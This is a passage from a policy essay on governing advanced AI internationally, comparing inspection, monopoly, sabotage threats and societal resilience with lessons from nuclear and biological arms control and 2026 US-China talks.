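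*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is fairly hopeful that states could make such a standoff stable by increasing their ability to see and sabotage each other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence but argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Relying on sabotage also conflicts with non-proliferation, because the weak security that lets a rival sabotage a model may also let it steal the weights.

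Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear program. But force can also reduce visibility, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. A government whose data center had just been bombed might be just as unwilling to reveal where it had moved the surviving chips.

MAIM isn't meant to stop terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose the controls on chips and weights for that purpose. It also isn't meant to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable regime that includes verification. A reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests states might agree to keep their chips in large, visible data centers and disclose how many chips they have. Sabotage threats would then have delayed inspection, or helped bring it about, but not replaced it.

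In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes that the two powers show restraint, reassure each other and become more resilient rather than threaten preventive war.

### Using a delay to prepare

Resilience is the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it. Toner would build it during the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. The restrictions that create this delay can be fairly mild, such as staging a release or temporarily keeping the weights of new models private. The result depends on how much defenders get done before the delay ends.

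A good forecast gives them more time:

preparation time = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

Suppose a new model that can break into hospital networks appears in July, and a model that anyone can download matches it the following January. Defenders who start in July have six months to prepare. If tests of weaker models had given a clear warning the previous January, defenders would have had twelve months, without further restrictions on anyone.

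Toner therefore values uplift trials, in which AI companies measure how much a model helps people with tasks related to biological weapons. In 2025 Toner judged that models able to help novices make known pathogens were already clearly foreseeable, so the time to prepare for them had begun.

To counter cyberattacks, Toner suggests a large program to teach the operators of power grids and other critical services about AI-driven threats and help them change their security practices. Software companies would use the best available models to build defensive tools before attackers had equally capable models. Governments would also plan how to restore services after a major attack, since some attacks will succeed.

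The biological measures include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. Toner would also invest in treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine, and in factories that could quickly mass-produce whatever was needed. Toner is not a specialist in either field and offers these as illustrations.

The measures take very different amounts of time. A programmer can sometimes repair a software flaw in an afternoon, but the first Covid vaccines to pass large trials reached the public in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was extraordinarily fast, but in early December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the frontier overall. If biological skills spread that quickly, a vaccine program that began when the capability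 first appeared would finish far too late. Masks and air filters help against many airborne diseases, so governments can buy them before knowing which disease to expect.

These measures also intrude on privacy, though mostly only slightly. DNA screening reveals what laboratories and companies order. Testing sewage for viruses can detect illness in a neighborhood without identifying anyone, but tracing individual patients reveals much more. Repairing software usually requires no information about its users.

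Toner admits that adaptation might fail. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to prepare. Several new threats might arrive at once, or critical services might change too slowly. Toner is also much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control, since societies have little experience with such problems.

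### More flaws found than fixed

Software security is a test of whether defenders use the time they have. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Large companies can evidently repair flaws at this pace. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in any previous full year. But customers still have to install the updates, and an old machine in a hospital or water plant may run software that nobody maintains.

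Elsewhere there is a large backlog of unfixed flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list marked 217 as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, while another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers.

The true share may be higher, because maintainers can repair a flaw before anyone updates the list. Attackers also exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities, so defenders who could identify those would have far fewer to fix. But that percentage has hardly changed while the total number of recorded vulnerabilities has more than doubled, which implies that the number exploited has roughly doubled too.

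Finding flaws faster than anyone repairs them can help attackers if the details leak or someone with a similar model finds the same flaws. A 13-day head start, like the one with Gemini 4 Carbon, is probably too short for thousands of volunteers and small companies to make their repairs. More money for maintainers might therefore help more than a longer head start.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and recommend reforming institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of human and organizational change will largely determine when its effects arrive. The backlog of repairs fits their view, since AI has made finding flaws much faster, while the organizations that must fix them have not sped up as much.

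But slow change may not protect anyone from misuse. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a hospital installing an update may first have to test it, get approval and take a scanner out of service.

RAND researchers have also been giving resilience more weight. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. Another RAND study argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily through infrastructure and supply chains. It adds that even a modest advantage in resilience could help a country overtake others that reached advanced AI first. This gives governments a selfish reason to invest in resilience, which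 they often lack for inspection.

### What each substitute costs

Inspection and resilience reduce different parts of the same risk:

expected harm = number of attackers × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

Suppose ten attackers a year each have a 10 percent chance of causing $1 billion in damage, for an expected annual loss of $1 billion. If cheaper AI raises their number to 100, inspectors would have to stop 90 of them to keep the loss the same. Defenders could instead cut each attacker's chance of success to 1 percent. Defense also gets harder as the capability spreads, but repairing a flaw blocks 100 attackers as well as it blocks ten, whereas inspectors have to find each attacker separately.

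| | What it can prevent | How long it might last | Privacy | Control | Harm accepted if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Large prohibited training runs; small ones less and less | Decades at the frontier, years for a fixed capability | Little lost at data centers, a great deal if it reaches homes | Owners must follow the agreed limits | A secret project succeeds |
| Monopoly | Rival frontier projects | As long as advanced AI needs scarce chips | One body handles everyone's requests | States give up their own advanced AI | One group gains unrivaled power |
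| Sabotage threats | Rival states' largest projects, or at least their speed | Some years | Spying without consent, mainly on developers | A rival can stop a project by force | War, or dominance by one state |
| Resilience | Damage more than access | As long as defenders keep up | Little for software repairs, more for disease monitoring | Few limits after the initial delay | Some attacks succeed, possibly including a pandemic |

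Monopoly and sabotage threats mainly manage rivalry between states. They do little about a small group that has downloaded a model, because a state with a monopoly can't take back the copies and no state can attack every building that holds a few servers. Resilience is the only substitute that still works after a capability has spread, so even a government that prefers inspection has good reason to invest in it.

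How much to rely on resilience depends on the damage a single failure could do. Engineers can usually restore a power grid after a cyberattack, although people may die in the meantime. A pandemic could kill millions before a vaccine was ready. More intrusion is therefore reasonable to contain a model with expert skill in virology than one that is good at hacking. Much of that intrusion could fall on suppliers of DNA and laboratory equipment.

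## Whether states would accept such a regime and keep it for decades

A government can buy masks or repair its own software without another country's agreement. Most of the other controls require several governments to agree and to keep their agreement through changes of leadership and unrelated disputes. Their willingness to do so depends a good deal on which of two bargains they are making.

### A club or a mutual limit

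One possible bargain is the suppliers' club that Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+, in which the leading states also agree on norms for using the technology and compensate the countries that go without it. In the other bargain, each leading state accepts a cap on itself that it would never accept alone, so it needs proof that the others are keeping to theirs.

Who the checks affect depends on what the agreement bans. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop anyone from publishing the weights of a model with expert skill in virology, the checks would mostly affect developers who release models. An agreement not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations would require inspectors to have access to the most secret data centers in both countries.

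Rival states can cooperate to keep a weapon from others while they are still in an arms race with each other. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted West Germany to have a bomb, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the NPT. The American stockpile peaked that same year at about 31,000 warheads.

An AI non-proliferation regime without China couldn't keep much out of circulation, because Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models. Yet American export controls treat China as an outsider. The NPT didn't have this problem, because the Soviet Union helped to run the nuclear regime from the start.

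### Have major powers ever given up a weapon they needed?

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers agreed to stop developing an important weapon that had no substitute. Their list of arms control treaties goes back to the mid-nineteenth century. Smaller states have accepted such limits, but they could often rely on a great power for protection, and great powers have no comparable protector.

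States could accept a ban on biological weapons without verification because a violation wouldn't have threatened the great powers' survival. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, but its negotiators left out verification because they believed it was impossible. The great powers already had nuclear weapons, and germs can infect the attacker's own side. British analysts thought biological weapons would have a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb".

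Missile defense fits this pattern less well. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a few defensive sites. Emery-Xu and colleagues are largely right that the systems of that period wouldn't have changed the strategic balance anyway, and that Washington withdrew once the technology began to look workable. But the treaty also banned developing and testing defenses based at sea, in the air or in space, so it restricted development as well as deployment for 30 years.

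Nuclear testing is a harder case, because states use tests to develop new warheads. The partial test ban of 1963 still allowed underground tests, which the CTBT of 1996 would forbid. By then the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests, and could use the results in computer simulations that partly replaced new tests. China signed after only 45. This is weak evidence that a major power will accept a freeze while it is behind, since neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

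The claim holds up fairly well, but it is hard to disprove, because once a ban has succeeded, a historian can usually find another weapon that did the same job as the banned one.

For AI, the lesson depends on what an agreement would limit. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen gives a nuclear-armed state nothing it needs for its defense, so stopping the model's spread resembles the ban on biological weapons. The main cost would be economic, because the same model might also help design medicines. If superintelligence could neutralize nuclear weapons, however, nothing else would substitute for it, and a mutual limit on it would be the first of its kind.

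Emery-Xu and colleagues think such a limit is easiest to agree on before anyone knows who is winning. A state that might lose the race has reason to want rules, whereas a clear leader would need an enormous concession to give up its advantage. Leading states also overrate how long their advantage will last. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

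### Compensating the countries left out

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that remote access to AI could compensate excluded countries, much as civilian nuclear aid does under the NPT. Remote access has one clear advantage over supplying a reactor, which is that the country can use the model without possessing it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

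Remote access could also be fairly cheap. Suppose each person in a country of 50 million uses 10,000 tokens a day on a model like Amazon's Ergo. That would take about 5.5 × 10²² operations a day, which 1,600 H100s could perform at the rate assumed earlier for training. Chips are less efficient at answering questions than at training, so a cautious planner might allow for 8,000. At $3 an hour each, they would cost about $210 million a year, or roughly $4 per person.

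Giving the country the 8,000 chips as compensation, however, would soon spread the capability the club had promised to contain. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, in two years those chips could reproduce a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today in about ten days.

The drawback of remote access is that it makes states dependent on the supplier. Customers around the world lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in one evening in June 2026, while a power reactor whose supplier stops deliveries can usually run for a year or more on the fuel already inside. The IAEA also keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their supply for political reasons. An AI club could similarly keep a reserve data center in a neutral country, which would continue to serve each member unless an international board found that the member had broken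 the rules.

Remote access also leaks some of the capability through distillation, in which users train their own model on the outputs of the original. The more access a state is given, the harder it is to tell whether a ministry is copying the model or just using it heavily.

Excluded countries seem to want more than access. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) describes governments asking for a greater role in making the rules as well as more AI capacity. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub so that every country would get the basic benefits, and President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention. Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

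Even a rich ally may want to build its own AI. French President Emmanuel Macron said every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That would be hard to reconcile with a group of states that restricts both.

The NPT suggests that a regime can survive a lot of resentment. Many members think the nuclear powers never seriously tried to negotiate disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. But those 122 states stayed in the NPT, probably because most of them are safer if their neighbors stay in it too.

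### What the two leading powers agreed to in 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September that an AI deal between the United States and China would be "like a one-page document". The NPT has eleven articles, but the standard agreement that lets the IAEA check compliance has 116 paragraphs.

The United States and China have made slow progress toward an agreement on AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to restart official AI talks, which the two governments had not held since 2024. American officials wanted a dedicated round before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and a working group of technical experts with authority to negotiate. Instead, AI became one item in a round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this as the first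 AI dialogue held under the trade mechanism.

At the September summit, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though some analysts valued the working-level contacts.

The planned agenda shows how early the US-China AI talks are. In *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an account linked to China's state broadcaster expected the November round to cover what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what to do about a government that fails to report one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 11 that work on the new round had begun, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Chinese service of Russia's Sputnik agency.

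Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls, including those on overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new controls to test the improvement in relations. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

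None of these agreements limits what either country may train or release, or allows inspections. An incident channel could still be useful. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed the partial test ban less than two months later. But a hotline costs almost nothing and exposes no secrets, so agreeing to one is weak evidence that a government would admit inspectors.

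### Washington, Beijing, Moscow and the UN

Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. At a Security Council meeting the next day, the French foreign minister called for common rules and stronger safeguards within the UN. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that the American representative, Michael Kratsios, answered that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

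China and Russia also object to a Western-led regime, but for different reasons. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China wants the UN to be the main channel. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson criticized "closed and exclusive" circles when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Chinese experts quoted in Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) go further and see both sides of the American debate about slowing down AI as attempts to hold China back.

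Russia told the Security Council that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Its UN mission also warned that the Council's Western members might impose a self-interested approach on everyone else, according to *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ.

These objections are hard to meet together. Bringing China into the club would answer most of its complaint about exclusion but strengthen Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping. A UN convention would give Pakistan a say, but the United States has rejected that approach, and a consensus requirement would give Russia a veto.

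### Proposals from the AI industry

Some of the pressure for an agreement comes from people who build AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei also wanted systems that let states evaluate frontier models and verify commitments. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

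Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation for leading developers. They would have to assess risks, admit outside testers and host evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies would write rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for evaluators more easily than a new rival can. But the rules would apply only to frontier developers, and the waiting period would hurt the leaders most.

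That waiting period would also be hard for the United States to keep up alone. In early December the best open-weight model, from China, was 93 days behind the best proprietary one. If American developers waited 90 days at each large step and Chinese developers didn't, the lead in released models could soon disappear. Amodei's domestic plan therefore needs something like the verification he asked for at the UN, at least if American voters care about staying ahead.

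Researchers from the two countries have got further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors published on November 24, discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked. It divides the methods into oversight, mathematical or technical proof, and checks built into infrastructure, and recommends that both countries help develop the tools so that both can trust them. It doesn't claim that all the methods are ready, and it commits neither government to anything.

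### Treaties that lasted and treaties that ended

An agreement made now and meant to last 30 years would have to survive eight American presidential elections. If it had a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 55 percent chance of lasting that long. At 5 percent a year, the chance would be about 21 percent.

| Treaty | In force | Inspections | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
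| Outer Space Treaty, no nuclear weapons in orbit | Since 1967 | None in orbit | No known violation of that ban |
| NPT | Since 1970 | IAEA safeguards | North Korea left; three nuclear-armed states never joined |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | None; satellites only | The United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | None | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for years |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | On site until 2001 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
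| New START, limits on long-range nuclear weapons | 2011–2026 | Up to 18 a year, until 2020 | Expired |

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Quantify* that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. Yet the two treaties in the table with the most intrusive inspections between rivals have both ended, and two with no inspections are still in force. Governments insist on inspections for the weapons that matter most, which are also the ones they are most tempted to reacquire, so this pattern doesn't show that inspections shorten a treaty's life.

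A treaty can also survive without preventing what it bans. The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, then built a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty survived partly because other great powers had never relied on it for their safety.

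The NPT has done much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them in 2026. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many countries didn't want a bomb or couldn't afford one. It also failed in important cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

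New START, the most recent arms control treaty to end, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, and inspectors made more than 300 visits to verify this. The visits stopped during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The visits had worked well, but relations between the two governments had become too poor for inspections to continue.

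### What the lasting agreements had in common

Powerful states worked hard on the NPT. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite scholars who think Washington gave non-proliferation the same priority as rebuilding Europe and managing the Cold War balance of power. The United States protected allies that stayed non-nuclear and threatened those that wavered. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work toward a bomb. American policy on AI chips, by contrast, has reversed more than once in about a year.

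Members also got benefits they would lose by leaving, such as reactor fuel, protection or confidence about their neighbors. Remote access to AI could give countries a similar reason to stay, as long as it remained better than what they could download for free. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, so that lead is far from certain to last.

The technical rules could be updated without amending the treaty. After its inspectors missed Iraq's secret nuclear program, the IAEA added the Additional Protocol without states having to renegotiate the NPT. New START was much less flexible because it allowed only one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021.

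An AI agreement would need more flexibility than any of these. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.3 × 10²² in five years. If the treaty itself set the threshold, states would have to ratify every change, so a technical body would have to update it instead, perhaps every few months. That would give the body a great deal of power, and each time it lowered the threshold, inspections would extend to people who had never agreed to them.

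A regime's membership can also become outdated. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that institutions usually reflect the balance of power when they were created, and that states contest them more as that balance shifts. The INF Treaty bound the United States and Russia but not China, which built up the kind of missiles the other two had given up. American officials gave this as one reason for leaving the treaty.

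Lasting regimes have also tolerated some cheating. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000, some of it almost to weapons grade. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but didn't refer the country to the Security Council. The ABM Treaty survived a much larger violation, a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The United States complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down.

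### If one violation could be decisive

Panda and co-author James McKeon, who both come from the nuclear weapons field, advise AI experts not to judge verification by the worst case. They accept that this is difficult for governments, because the worst case is harder to ignore when a technology is more dangerous. Uncertainty about a rival then encourages expensive precautions. In their view, politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and a government that wants absolute certainty will never get an agreement.

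American negotiators settled on a more modest standard in the 1980s. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, told the Senate that verification was effective if it could reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit of cheating. By that standard, a few hidden missiles didn't matter much, since neither side could use them to escape retaliation.

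Emery-Xu and colleagues explain why AI might be different. Rivals usually cooperate because they deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that cheats expects the others to punish it later. That deterrent would fail if one violation produced an AI system powerful enough to prevent any retaliation. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have a serious reason to reject Nitze's standard.

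Even then, an imperfect agreement may be better than none. Suppose that without an agreement a rival has probability p of getting a decisive system first. With one, the rival cheats successfully with probability c, and inspectors would catch a fraction d of those attempts in time. The agreement reduces the expected harm if:

c × (1 − d) × L < p

Here L is the factor by which the honest side's restraint multiplies the harm from a rival's success. With the invented values p = 30 percent, c = 40 percent and d = 60 percent, the left side is 16 percent when L = 1, so the agreement is a clear improvement even though inspectors miss two attempts in five. If restraint doubles that harm (L = 2), the left side rises to 32 percent and the agreement is slightly worse than no agreement.

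A nervous government could ask for better detection, or it could reduce L by staying able to catch up. For example, it might keep its chips and its best researchers together under the agreement, ready to resume work if the other side cheats. But that would also let it break the agreement quickly itself, so both sides would need early warning.

The worst case is harder to dismiss when the regime restricts a fixed capability, because a single public release of a dangerous model can't be undone. But without an agreement, there would probably be more releases, and sooner. If a regime failed after five years, people could still have used that time to prepare vaccines and repair software, provided they didn't mistake it for permanent protection.

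Panda and McKeon also advise doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. For example, an international group of seismologists began designing a network to monitor a nuclear test ban in 1976, twenty years before governments finished negotiating the CTBT. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later both countries ratified a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests.

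For AI, Panda and McKeon propose an exchange between verification experts. American and Chinese engineers could start in a small rented data center in a third country, using a model whose weights are already public. One team would try to hide a training run while the other tried to find it, and then they would switch roles. Neither government would have to reveal a secret, and both would learn how much cheating their equipment could miss.
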